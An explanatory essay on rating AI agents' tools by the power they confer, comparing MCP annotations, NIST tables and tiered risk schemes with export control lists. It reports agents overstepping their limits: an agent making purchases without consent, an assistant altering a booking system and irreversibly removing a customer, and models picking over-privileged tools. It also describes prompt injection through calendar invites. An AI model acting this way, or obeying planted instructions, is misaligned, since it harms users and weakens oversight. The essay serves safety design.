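# Rating AI agents' tools by the power they give, and what export control lists teach about it

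## What does it mean to rate an agent's tool by the power it gives?

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by taking actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with a set of tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, or to run a computation there. For example, a tool might open a file, search the web, send an email or transfer money. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), says that people still set the goals, constraints and permissions. The agent can then carry on with little supervision.

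Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Measured by downloads, tools that change things, rather than just read or analyse them, rose from 27% to 65% of use over those months. Most of these tools do fairly modest jobs, such as editing files, but some move money.

Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide which tools to give it, and a warning label on each tool would help. The label could rate the tool by the power it gives. A rater works out what an agent could do with the tool and how much harm that could cause, without guessing what anybody intends. Governments already control exports in roughly this way, using lists that define sensitive goods by their technical features.

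### How an agent uses a tool

A model without tools can only advise. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands. The model lists the steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email.

When a model uses a tool, separate code carries out the operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the sequence. The developer first supplies a description of each tool, including a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool takes. When the model needs a tool, it produces a structured request containing the tool's name and the inputs. The developer's application runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then either makes another request or gives its final answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code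 and the application only reads the outcome. OpenAI documents much the same loop for its models.

Two features of this arrangement matter for rating. First, other software or a person can refuse the model's request before it is carried out. Second, the model receives only the tool's description and its results, never the code behind it. Somebody who rates a tool from its description alone hasn't seen the code either.

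Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's application gets a list of these tools from the server, gives it to the model, and passes the model's requests back to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that describes this process, uses a tool named get_weather as its example. The tool takes a city name or zip code, and a call with "New York" returns the temperature and sky conditions. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

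An MCP tool description can also carry annotations, which are labels for how the tool behaves, for example that it only reads. Under the specification, an application must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The standard therefore has a place for a danger label, but an application has no general reason to believe it. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a server that a user has already approved can often change what it does, or which data it reaches, without fresh approval, so a rating can only cover one version of a tool.

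### Five tools for an office assistant

Suppose a small firm gives its office manager an AI assistant with five tools, all of familiar kinds.

- **read_calendar** returns the manager's private calendar entries, some of which strangers wrote, because outsiders can send invitations.
- **search_web** sends a query to a search engine and returns text from public web pages.
- **send_email** sends a message, in the manager's name, to any address.
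- **pay_invoice** moves money from the firm's bank account to the account that an invoice names.
- **run_shell** executes any command on the manager's computer, with all the rights the manager has there.

Together they form the assistant's toolset, meaning all the tools available to one agent in one session. The clearest example of a general-purpose tool here is run_shell. Such a tool gives an agent access to an unconstrained environment, so nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do with it. Stein also classes web search as general-purpose, though only for reading.

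Most people would probably rank run_shell as the most dangerous of the five. The middle of the ranking is harder. Is it worse to be able to email anyone or pay anyone? A rater worried about losing money will answer differently from one worried about leaking secrets, and neither is obviously wrong.

### Capability, affordance, permission and intent

Discussions of agent risk often run together four things that a rating has to keep apart. The payment tool shows the differences well.

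A report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines *capability* as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with good prompting and enough resources. A model that can read an invoice, find the total and fill in a payment form has the capability to pay bills, even if nobody has connected it to a bank.

Connecting pay_invoice to a bank creates an *affordance*, an action that a tool and its setting make possible for an agent, whether or not the agent takes it. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system that is good at writing emails cannot use that skill on anyone without access to the infrastructure for sending them. Likewise, a model too weak to fill in the form gains little from pay_invoice.

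A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance, and it usually covers only part of what the affordance allows. The firm might let the assistant pay only known suppliers, or only sums under €500. In another of Stix and colleagues' examples, a system can reach a social media site and read the posts but may not publish any. Permissions can also be far too broad. The NSA describes how users of an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, grant blanket access that lets the tools read and write in both private and public projects. Malicious or compromised tools could then make private material public.

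If the firm instructs the assistant to ask before making any payment over €500, the assistant can still pay without asking, unless the bank's computer rejects such payments. Stix and colleagues recount a case from 2025 in which Operator, an OpenAI agent, bought something without the user's consent after the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases, but nothing besides that training prevented it from buying. It therefore seems right for a rater to give credit for limits that outside software enforces and none for limits that depend on the model's cooperation. A pop-up that asks the manager to approve each payment falls in between, because it depends on how carefully the manager reads it.

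*Intent* is what a person means to bring about, and more than one person's intent may affect what an agent does. The office manager wants to pay the electricity bill. A thief who has got into the manager's account wants the money. A stranger might hide an instruction in a calendar invitation, hoping the model will obey it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Models also have what researchers call propensities, the behaviours they tend to show in real use, and these may not match what anyone wants.

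Harm doesn't require bad intent from anyone. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant and a gym-booking system. The user wanted a place in a class. The assistant made unapproved changes in the system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo.

The vocabulary is not settled, which causes confusion. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, use "capability" for the actions a system can carry out with its tools and resources, which is close to what Stix and colleagues call an affordance. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of advanced models separates the two terms. The copy on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page lists the ability to use tools under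 capabilities and access to tools under affordances. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reads the code as requiring developers to look at both.

### Why rate affordances, and what that leaves out

Rating affordances is practical because a rater can inspect them before anything goes wrong. Someone can read the schema and code of pay_invoice, and check which bank account it draws on, before the assistant makes a payment. Intent often becomes clear only afterwards, if ever. Capability can be tested, but Stix and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of human control, what smaller skills make them up, or how much of each would be too much. They would prefer a framework based on capabilities and propensities, but no workable one exists, so they advise decision-makers to ask whether the task needs each affordance,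 consider every action it could enable, and narrow it with permissions.

This kind of rating also doesn't depend on motive. The pay_invoice tool makes the same payments possible whether the agent is following an honest manager, a thief or a hidden instruction, or has misread a decimal point. Stein makes a related argument about misaligned models, whose behaviour departs from what people want of them. The tendency to misbehave comes from the model, but its tools determine whether that tendency leads to a harmful act. This is mostly right, but Stein also notes that an agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user, so an agent could do harm even if all its tools had low ratings.

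The rating leaves out the model's skill, the agent's autonomy and the probability of harm. Access to run_shell lets a model that can find security holes do far more than one that can barely list files. Stein attributes autonomy to how a developer configures the agent, not to its tools. A danger rating describes the harm a tool makes possible, but a full estimate of risk would also need to cover how likely that harm is.

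The setting is more awkward, because only part of it belongs in the rating. Stix and colleagues contrast a system that transcribes archival documents for an army with one in active use for targeting. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that participants in a workshop of about 140 experts ran into the same difficulty, since any grouping of tools by risk depends on the conditions of deployment. The same pay_invoice code might draw on an account holding €300 or €3 million. Raters who ignore the balance miss most of what matters about the tool, but if they include it, the rating applies only to one firm's installation and the next firm has to start again.

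Khoo and colleagues argue that controls for each tool would be too granular and soon out of date. Many tools do the same job (they name four interchangeable web search services), and a single tool can do many jobs, as the GitHub server does when it both submits code and reads other people's proposed changes. This is a good argument against writing a separate rule for every product. It is a weaker argument against rating by affordance, since a rater can list the actions a tool allows and rate those, and four equivalent search services should then get similar ratings. But because one tool can do many jobs, its name is a poor guide to what the rating should cover.

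### What a good rating would need

A *danger rating* is a number or a word, such as "high", that describes how much harm a tool makes possible. It is based on what the tool lets an agent do, regardless of anyone's intent, and can apply to the tool in general or to one installation of it.

Export officials use a similar idea, the *dual-use item*, which is a good, a piece of software or a technology with both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. Agent tools also have both harmless and dangerous uses. The command shell that installs a security update can also wipe the disk, and Stein cites the use of general-purpose code-execution tools for cyber espionage in 2025.

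*Reliability* is the degree to which a rating stays the same when it should, especially when different people rate the same tool. Statisticians measure agreement between raters with figures such as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Reliability requires more than reproducibility, which the EU code defines as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Two raters can share all of those and still disagree about how bad it is to leak a calendar.

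*Validity* is whether the rating tracks the danger it is meant to measure. Ratings can be consistent without being valid. If raters mark every tool "high", they agree perfectly, but their ratings don't help anyone choose between tools. Validity is harder to check than reliability because a researcher needs separate evidence of how dangerous each tool is, not just a second rater.

*Gaming* means changing an item, its description or its packaging to get a lower rating without making the item less dangerous. For example, a vendor games the rating by renaming run_shell "project_helper" and annotating it as read-only. Restricting pay_invoice to known suppliers is not gaming, even if the vendor does it to get a better rating, because it makes the tool safer.

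Consistency, validity and resistance to gaming can conflict. Take the rule that any tool able to change something is dangerous and any tool that only reads is safe. Raters would seldom disagree about how to apply it. But it would put a tool that adds a calendar entry in the same class as pay_invoice, and it would rate read_calendar as safe even though that tool exposes private entries. Vendors would also know exactly where the line is, which would make the rule easier to game. An expert who studied each tool in its setting might judge the danger more accurately and be harder to fool, but a second expert might rate the same tool differently. Can ratings of agent tools meet all three aims at once?

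## How are agent tools rated today?

In August 2025 NIST wrote that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools. Researchers, governments and the maintainers of MCP have made partial schemes, but none has become the standard. Most were designed for a narrower purpose than rating danger in general, such as deciding when an application should stop and ask the user.

The schemes also rate different things, which makes them easy to confuse. A rating can apply to a tool such as pay_invoice, which is dangerous because it moves money. It can apply to a single call to that tool, and paying €40 to the electricity company is very different from paying €40,000 to an account opened yesterday. Or it can apply to the whole deployment, which includes the other four tools, the bank balance, the manager's instructions and any approval steps.

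One person can rate a tool in advance and share the result with everyone who uses the tool. A call can't be rated until the model has filled in the inputs, so in practice software has to do the rating. Rating a deployment takes in the most relevant facts, but each organisation has to do it for itself.

### Sorting tools by function and access

The experts at NIST's workshop proposed seven possible bases for classifying tools. They could sort tools by function (the actions a tool enables), access (whether it reaches outside resources and can write as well as read), or risk (how severe the possible harms are, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether effects persist and compound). They could also sort them by reliability (whether a given model can use the tool consistently), modality (plain text, robot commands and so on), how easily people can monitor the tool's effects, or how much discretion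 the agent has in using it. The participants did not choose between these, and some suggested combining several.

NIST turned two of the ideas into tables, one of which sorts tools by purpose. *Perception* tools let a model observe something, *reasoning* tools help it plan, calculate or remember, and *action* tools let it affect the environment directly. Of the office assistant's tools, search_web clearly belongs under perception and run_shell under action, but the others are harder to place. NIST gives a calendar as an example of an action tool, but read_calendar only reads, and NIST counts reading an internal database as perception. A payment tool could go under "authentication", where NIST puts wallets, or under "software extensions".

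These doubts do little harm, because nothing depends on the answer. NIST offers the table as a shared vocabulary, so that developers can tell customers what an agent can do and researchers can report a flaw in a recognisable kind of tool. The table doesn't rank the categories, and it puts both a phone call and a robotic arm under "action".

The other table comes closer to a danger rating. It crosses what a tool may do with whether the agent works in a trusted environment:

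| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Looking up documents in a known collection | Working in one application | Writing code in a trusted repository |
| **Untrusted environment** | Researching on the open web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

Danger plausibly grows towards the bottom right, although NIST assigns no scores. But the examples in the cells are whole agent systems, and a tool on its own has no fixed row. The run_shell tool belongs in one row when it runs on a sealed-off test machine and in the other when it runs on a computer that opens files from strangers. Even read_calendar is hard to place, because the calendar belongs to the firm but outsiders can write in it.

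### The four labels in MCP

The nearest thing to a common rating is the set of annotations that MCP's maintainers added to the standard in March 2025. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, explain how they work. The author of an MCP server can give each tool four yes-or-no labels:

- **readOnlyHint** means that the tool does not modify its environment. The default is no.
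- **destructiveHint** means that the tool's changes may destroy something and not merely add to it. The default is yes.
- **idempotentHint** means that an application can safely repeat a call with the same inputs. The default is no.
- **openWorldHint** means that the tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does, and not with a closed set of data. The default is yes.

A tool without labels therefore counts as able to write, possibly destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the outside world. These defaults are sensible because developers who want fewer restrictions have to fill in the labels. But the incentive works only if applications apply the defaults, and Hungerford and colleagues report that applications vary in how strictly they do so. Many servers still have no labels.

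Each label is supposed to help the application decide how to handle a tool call. The application might skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool from a trusted server, warn the user before a destructive call, retry a repeatable call that failed, or check the output of an open-world tool for planted instructions. The labels are most commonly used for confirmation. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent picks a deletion tool, the application can show the user which files the tool will delete before it runs.

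Most of the other possible uses did not yet exist in March 2026. No MCP application let users filter tools by label or displayed the labels when asking for approval. Most treated any server the user had installed as trustworthy. The closest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Hungerford and colleagues attribute the uneven adoption partly to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmation steps annoying and rely on sandboxes (sealed-off environments), while large companies want many more labels than exist.

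The labels were controversial from the start. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a label it had no reason to trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, thought applications should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. As a compromise, the designers called every label a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it, subject to the rule about untrusted servers.

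The sceptics had a strong case. Applications already treat unlabelled tools as risky by default, so only reassuring labels can change their behaviour, and those are the labels a dishonest server operator would have most reason to fake. Labels from an unknown server therefore add almost nothing. They are more useful inside a company that runs its own servers and can hold its developers to account. Software can also use them alongside other evidence, for example in a rule that blocks open-world tools once an agent has read private data.

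Even an honest developer can't always choose the right label. "Open world" might mean anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond the local machine. The right answer depends on where the server runs, which the developer often won't know when writing the label.

In March 2026 there were five proposals to extend the vocabulary. One, which GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote together after they found gaps while running MCP in production, would add labels for trust and sensitivity, including labels on the data that a tool returns. In April a new interest group, which can recommend changes but not make them, took over the discussion. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four proposals on the group's agenda. All four were still drafts, and only two were from the March list.

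One of the drafts, on "preflight checks", would move MCP from rating tools towards rating calls by letting the application ask the server about a particular call before making it. With fixed labels, if a tool can both read and delete files, its developer has to mark it destructive, and the user gets a warning even when the agent is only reading. Preflight checks would reduce these needless warnings, but the application would still rely on the server's answer.

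Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early version of another draft because he could not see what an application would do differently with the new labels. Hungerford and colleagues now suggest asking that question about every proposal. They also argue that if a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee should come from software that enforces it.

In July 2026, developers gained a new way to describe a tool's limits. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool's input schema may now use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, a language for describing data. A developer could write, for example, that any payment above €500 must include an approval code. A rater would learn more from such a schema than from a yes-or-no label, but someone would still have to check that the server rejects these payments when the code is missing.

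### Low, medium and high

Some developer guidance uses a danger rating with a few ordered levels. OpenAI's guide to building agents, for example, advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high based on factors such as write access, reversibility and financial impact. A high rating can make the application pause for a check or hand over to a person.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives a more exact version. The low tier holds tools that only read, or whose effects stay within the agent's own working state. The medium tier holds tools that change the user's data reversibly or on a small scale, such as one that moves a file. The high tier holds tools whose effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or that transfer something of value, such as tools that send email, delete records or transfer funds.

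Two annotators independently applied these criteria to the tools in the researchers' own test set. They disagreed, for example, about whether creating a draft was low or medium, and whether updating a calendar event should be high when the event might be a legal deadline. Each doubtful case received the higher label. Iyer and Babu reason that a label that is too high only adds an approval step, whereas one that is too low could expose a dangerous tool. That reasoning is fair for their system, but in a rating meant for general use, rounding up also crowds the top tier, which gives buyers less help in choosing between tools.

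In this system, the software hides a tool labelled medium or high from the model until the task needs it and a person or trusted check has authorised its use. Suppose the office assistant has to answer a supplier. At first, the model's tool list doesn't include send_email. The software adds it only after the assistant has read the supplier's message and trusted software has confirmed the recipient from verified data. Until then, an instruction hidden in the message cannot make the model send an email. It could still influence what the model writes afterwards, and a tool mistakenly labelled low would not have this protection.

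The labels also affect how the software plans a task. It gives each possible sequence of steps, π, a score, and prefers the lowest:

score(π) = Σ cost + λ × Σ risk

The sums run over the tools in the sequence. Each step adds 1 to the score, plus λ times a risk penalty of 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. λ reflects how cautious the operator wants to be. At the default of λ = 2, a low-risk step adds 1 in total, a medium-risk step 3 and a high-risk step 9. The software would therefore choose eight low-risk steps over one high-risk step if both routes reached the goal.

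These numbers are not derived from any property of the tools. Iyer and Babu describe 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high penalty exceed two medium ones, but 3 would do that too. They say that the order of the tiers and a wide gap at the top matter more than the exact value. A "4" beside one tool and a "1" beside another does not mean that the first is four times as dangerous.

A single scale also merges different kinds of danger. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, keep them apart by giving each tool five labels:

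- its **object**, which is local, external or physical
- its **action**, which is read, write or execute
- its **sensitivity**, which is low, moderate or high
- the **integrity** of what it returns, which is trusted or unfiltered
- the **privacy** of what it returns, which is general or personal

Ideally the developer would supply these labels, since they know how the tool works inside. The test collections that Ji and colleagues used often lacked that information, so they had a language model (OpenAI's o1 for one collection) propose the labels and people check and correct them. This saves work, and the researchers report that it stayed accurate, but the person checking starts from the model's answer and may be inclined to accept it.

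Written rules then use the labels to allow a call, block it or ask the user. Once unfiltered material from an external tool has reached the agent, one rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes. With suitable labels, this rule would stop the office assistant from paying an invoice after searching the web in the same task. When no rule matches, the system allows the call, which is the opposite of MCP's cautious default.

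In one test, the system wrongly blocked two harmless tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that in real use, labelling Wikipedia "trusted" would prevent such errors. It would, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, which is a good reason to call it unfiltered even if that label causes more interruptions.

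In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,600 tools into five levels of privilege, from reading public information at level 1 to destructive or security-critical actions at level 5. They don't say who or what assigned the levels. Sports and music tools were mostly in the lowest two levels, while finance and social platforms had many more tools at level 3 and above. Overall, though, the tools' existing subject categories did not closely match their privilege levels, so a rater can't rely on a tool's subject alone.

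Yang and colleagues used the levels to build a test, not to control an agent. In each of 544 scenarios, a model could choose among six tools that could all do the task, three of which had more privilege than it needed. Six of the eleven models used an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the lower-privilege ones. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while three models stayed below 10%. Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool reduced this behaviour, but less so after a lower-privilege tool had returned a temporary error. Newer models may do better, but the result is still a reason to prefer ratings that outside software acts on over ratings that the model only reads.

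### Where the schemes disagree

The table below rates the office assistant's tools under two schemes, assuming honest developers. Iyer and Babu themselves class searching and reading as low-risk, and sending email and transferring funds as high-risk. The rating for run_shell follows from their criteria.

| Tool | MCP: read-only? | MCP: destructive? | MCP: safe to repeat? | MCP: open world? | Three-tier rating |
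|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_calendar | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Arguable | Low |
| search_web | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes | Low |
| send_email | No | No | No | Yes | High |
| pay_invoice | No | Arguable | No, unless the bank rejects duplicates | Yes | High |
| run_shell | No | Yes | No | Yes | High |

The ratings conflict most clearly over email. Hungerford and colleagues advise developers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something, and sending a message deletes nothing. An application that warned users only about destructive tools would then give no warning before emailing a firm's secrets to a stranger. Correctly labelling the tool "non-destructive" makes the application less careful than leaving it unlabelled. Iyer and Babu rate the same tool as high-risk, because outsiders see the message and nobody can take it back. Their rating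 is better for any firm worried about leaks.

Two honest developers could easily disagree about the MCP label for pay_invoice, because a payment can be described as adding an entry to a ledger or as removing money from an account.

The three tiers do worse at the lower end. They treat read_calendar and search_web alike, although read_calendar returns private entries and both tools can bring in text written by strangers. MCP's open-world label at least warns about web search. Neither scheme marks the calendar as private, but Ji and colleagues' privacy label would. At the upper end, the tiers can't separate send_email from run_shell, even though a command shell can do far more, probably including sending email.

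Both schemes could give some dangerous tools mild ratings. Stix and colleagues cite access to cloud accounts and credentials, which an AI system could use to allocate itself resources or widen its privileges. Creating an account destroys nothing, so MCP's destructive label need not apply. Someone can also delete the account later, which points to Iyer and Babu's medium tier. The danger is what the agent could do next with the account, and neither scheme has a label for that.

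### Rating calls and deployments

Governments have mostly asked organisations to assess a whole deployment rather than rate each tool. Singapore launched its framework at Davos in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, calls it the first in the world to give businesses comprehensive guidance on deploying agents responsibly. The May 2026 version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

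The organisation that deploys the agent does the rating. It considers how much harm a failure could do, given the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, the range of its actions, whether it can write as well as read, and whether anyone can reverse what it does. It also considers how likely a failure is, which depends partly on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and whether an outside company runs the agent. IMDA illustrates each factor with a pair of contrasting examples. For reversibility, an agent that schedules meetings can reschedule them after a mistake, while one that emails outsiders cannot undo the message. IMDA sets no points or threshold, and the organisation decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

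IMDA also recommends human approval at certain points, usually for individual tool calls. Candidates include irreversible actions, such as payments, messages and permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase. A label on a tool could not capture unusual behaviour or users' limits, because they depend on the inputs and on what is normal for that organisation. But if an agent asks for approval too often, people may start approving requests without reading them, which IMDA calls alert fatigue.

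In one of IMDA's case studies, a business automation company called Dayos rated types of task for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before switching the agent on, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

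Unlike most schemes, Dayos ties its scores directly to different treatment, but the boundaries between its tiers are less convincing. It puts access requests in the automated tier and changes to permissions in the forbidden one, though granting somebody access often means changing that person's permissions. It also counts password resets as fully reversible, but if a reset lets an intruder into an account, a second reset doesn't undo the exposure of what was in it.

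MSD, a pharmaceutical company, rates whole agents on five levels of agency. The rating takes into account the actions and data available to an agent and the degree of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review. The company's technology architects review those at the higher levels, and MSD is building software to enforce its rules while these agents run.

Annex XIII of the European Union's AI Act sets out criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One criterion, on capabilities, mentions the tools the model has access to, but the annex contains no scale for rating those tools.

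Stix and colleagues propose sorting deployments into high-stakes and other, though they don't offer a scale for tools either. A deployment is high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and if complexity or lack of time could let the failure spread before anyone stops it. Their suggested list includes critical infrastructure, some military uses and AI research itself. In a few cases, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would refuse deployment whatever the benefits or safeguards. Elsewhere they would have officials repeat their review of affordances and permissions at set intervals, and take into account that a more advanced system might persuade its users to grant more access. An assistant with run_shell would almost certainly count as high-stakes in a power grid's control room, but probably not at the small firm.

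## How do export control lists classify things by what they can do?

Governments were sorting goods by technical danger long before anyone labelled agent tools. Their main instrument is the *control list*, an official list of items that companies may not export without a licence. It defines these items by their technical features. Many entries cover dual-use items such as machine tools, chemicals, sensors and encryption software. EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of the goods the EU sold abroad, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

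A typical entry on an export control list describes what an item is or can do, without mentioning who wants it. The wider system does consider purpose, both in whether a part counts as "specially designed" for something and when officials look at the buyer.

### Where the lists come from

Most entries on export control lists start in informal groups of governments. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It succeeded COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War committee on strategic trade. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a background page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the founding agreement to December 1995. Other groups cover missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological goods. Members agree on common lists, but the lists have no legal force until each government writes them into its own law.

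The EU's control list is Annex I of Regulation 2021/821. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) merges the Wassenaar controls with those of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological items) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the equivalent Commerce Control List. Most plainly military goods are on a separate US Munitions List, under the State Department.

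Annex I and the Commerce list both sort items into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, for broad fields such as nuclear materials or aerospace. Each category has five product groups, marked by letters: A for equipment and components, B for the machines that test or produce them, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning the know-how needed to develop, make or use an item. A missile engine, the furnace that helps make it, the alloy in it, its control software and its blueprints can therefore each have a separate entry.

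### One entry taken apart

eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, covers both shotguns and encryption software. The shotgun entry, 0A502, is easy to follow without engineering training. The 0 is the category, which includes both firearms and nuclear materials. The A is the product group, and 502 identifies the entry.

Entry 0A502 covers shotguns that are neither automatic nor semi-automatic, along with their trigger mechanisms, magazines and breech mechanisms. Its notes exclude equipment for slaughtering domestic animals, arms designed solely for signals or flares, and shotguns made in or before 1898, which count as antiques. Under another note, a shotgun stays in the entry even if someone replaces its shoulder stock with a pistol grip.

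The main technical parameter is barrel length, which determines the reasons for control:

| Barrel length | Reasons for control |
|---|---|
| Under 18 inches | National security, regional stability, firearms convention, crime control, UN controls, anti-terrorism |
| 18 inches to under 24 | Firearms convention, crime control, UN controls |
| 24 inches or more | Firearms convention, a different level of crime control, UN controls |

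Most of these reasons have a column in the Commerce Country Chart, a BIS table with a row for every country. An X where the row and column meet means the exporter needs a licence, unless an exception applies. For 0A502, one exception covers some shipments of triggers or magazines worth no more than $500.

A classification is therefore a code with a set of concerns attached, not a score. A 17-inch gun raises more concerns than a 25-inch one, but no official has to turn the difference into a number, as Iyer and Babu did for agent tools. The entry depends little on the buyer, although an extra crime-control column applies to guns with the longest barrels if they are for sale to the police.

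The lists also have rules for combinations. A kit of gun parts takes the classification of its most restricted part, but a complete gun taken apart and packed as a kit is still classified as a gun.

### The order of review

Many items fit more than one description, so exporters need a rule for which description wins. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* provides one. The exporter first checks the Munitions List, and if the item is there, the Commerce list doesn't apply. Otherwise the exporter works through six steps:

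1. Use the item's general characteristics to find the likely category.
2. Find the product group within it.
3. Check the "600 series", which holds military items that used to be under the State Department's rules, and the similar entries for spacecraft. Look for a paragraph that describes the item specifically. These entries override all others.
4. Check the catch-all paragraphs in those same entries, which cover unnamed parts "specially designed" for a listed item.
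5. Read the remaining entries in the product group, starting from the first.
6. If nothing fits, label the item EAR99, the class for everything that is subject to the regulations but not on the list.

The order settles conflicts in advance, in favour of the stricter military entries. It also gives two people classifying the same item the same starting and stopping points, which none of the current schemes for agent tools does. The individual steps still require judgement, much of it about what "specially designed" means.

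### What "specially designed" catches and releases

A list can name a military aircraft but not every hinge and cable inside it, so the US regulations use a two-part definition. Paragraph (a) covers a set of items, and paragraph (b) excludes some of them.

Paragraph (a) has two tests. An item meets the first if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the entry. The second is very broad and covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item, including every screw.

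Paragraph (b) corrects for that by exempting some parts. Fasteners and similar small parts, such as the nut-plates mentioned in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, are exempt whatever product they go into. A part is also exempt if an unlisted product already in production uses one with the same function and performance and an equivalent form. Finally, a part is exempt if its developers intended it from the start for both listed and unlisted products, or for no particular product.

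Suppose a firm makes a mounting bracket for a military drone. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* (2026) explains that in August 2026 BIS added a paragraph to 9A610, the 600-series entry for military aircraft, that lists brackets, propellers, chargers and carrying cases specially designed for such drones. The bracket is a part for use in a listed drone, so paragraph (a) of the "specially designed" definition catches it. If the firm already sells an equivalent bracket for film-camera cranes, which are not on the list, paragraph (b) releases it. The firm then continues to step 5, and if no other entry describes the bracket, the bracket is classified as EAR99.

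BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* say that the "peculiarly responsible" test alone decides whether a finished item or a material is specially designed. Some notes use "specially designed" to describe what an entry does *not* cover. For those notes, BIS tells exporters to apply only paragraph (a), because the note itself already excludes items from the entry.

This rule classifies things partly by what their designers intended, not just by what they can do. Two identical brackets can end up in different classes because their designers had different uses in mind. An engineer couldn't tell them apart by examining them, and an exporter who relies on the designers' intentions needs documents from the time of development to prove them. Intent also matters for whole drones. According to Steptoe, BIS now says that if a maker adds even one minor feature for a military customer that a civilian version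 would lack, the maker should review the drone as a possible military item.

"Specially designed" doesn't have a single meaning across control lists. The *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), treats equipment as "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. The annex uses two broader phrases to cover more items. "Designed or modified" includes items that suit a particular application but also work elsewhere, such as a titanium-coated pump built for a missile that can handle other corrosive fluids. "Capable of" applies to any item that suits the purpose, whatever it was designed for, so any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" operating in a guidance system. This last phrase comes closest to rating items by what they can do, but it also covers more harmless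 goods than the other two.

### Who classifies, and what a licence adds

In most cases, exporters classify their own products. They compare the product with the list, choose a code and ship accordingly, and officials may never review the choice. The exporter usually knows the product best, but also has the most to gain from a lenient classification.

A US company that is unsure of an item's classification can ask BIS for an official one. The Federal Register rule (2013) that introduced BIS's current definition of "specially designed" included a section on requests to confirm that an item falls outside it. If it's unclear whether an item belongs on the Munitions List, the State Department decides. In the EU, companies also start by classifying their own goods. The Commission publishes a table to help them find the right code, but AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a company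 that sells export software, warns that the table isn't legally binding.

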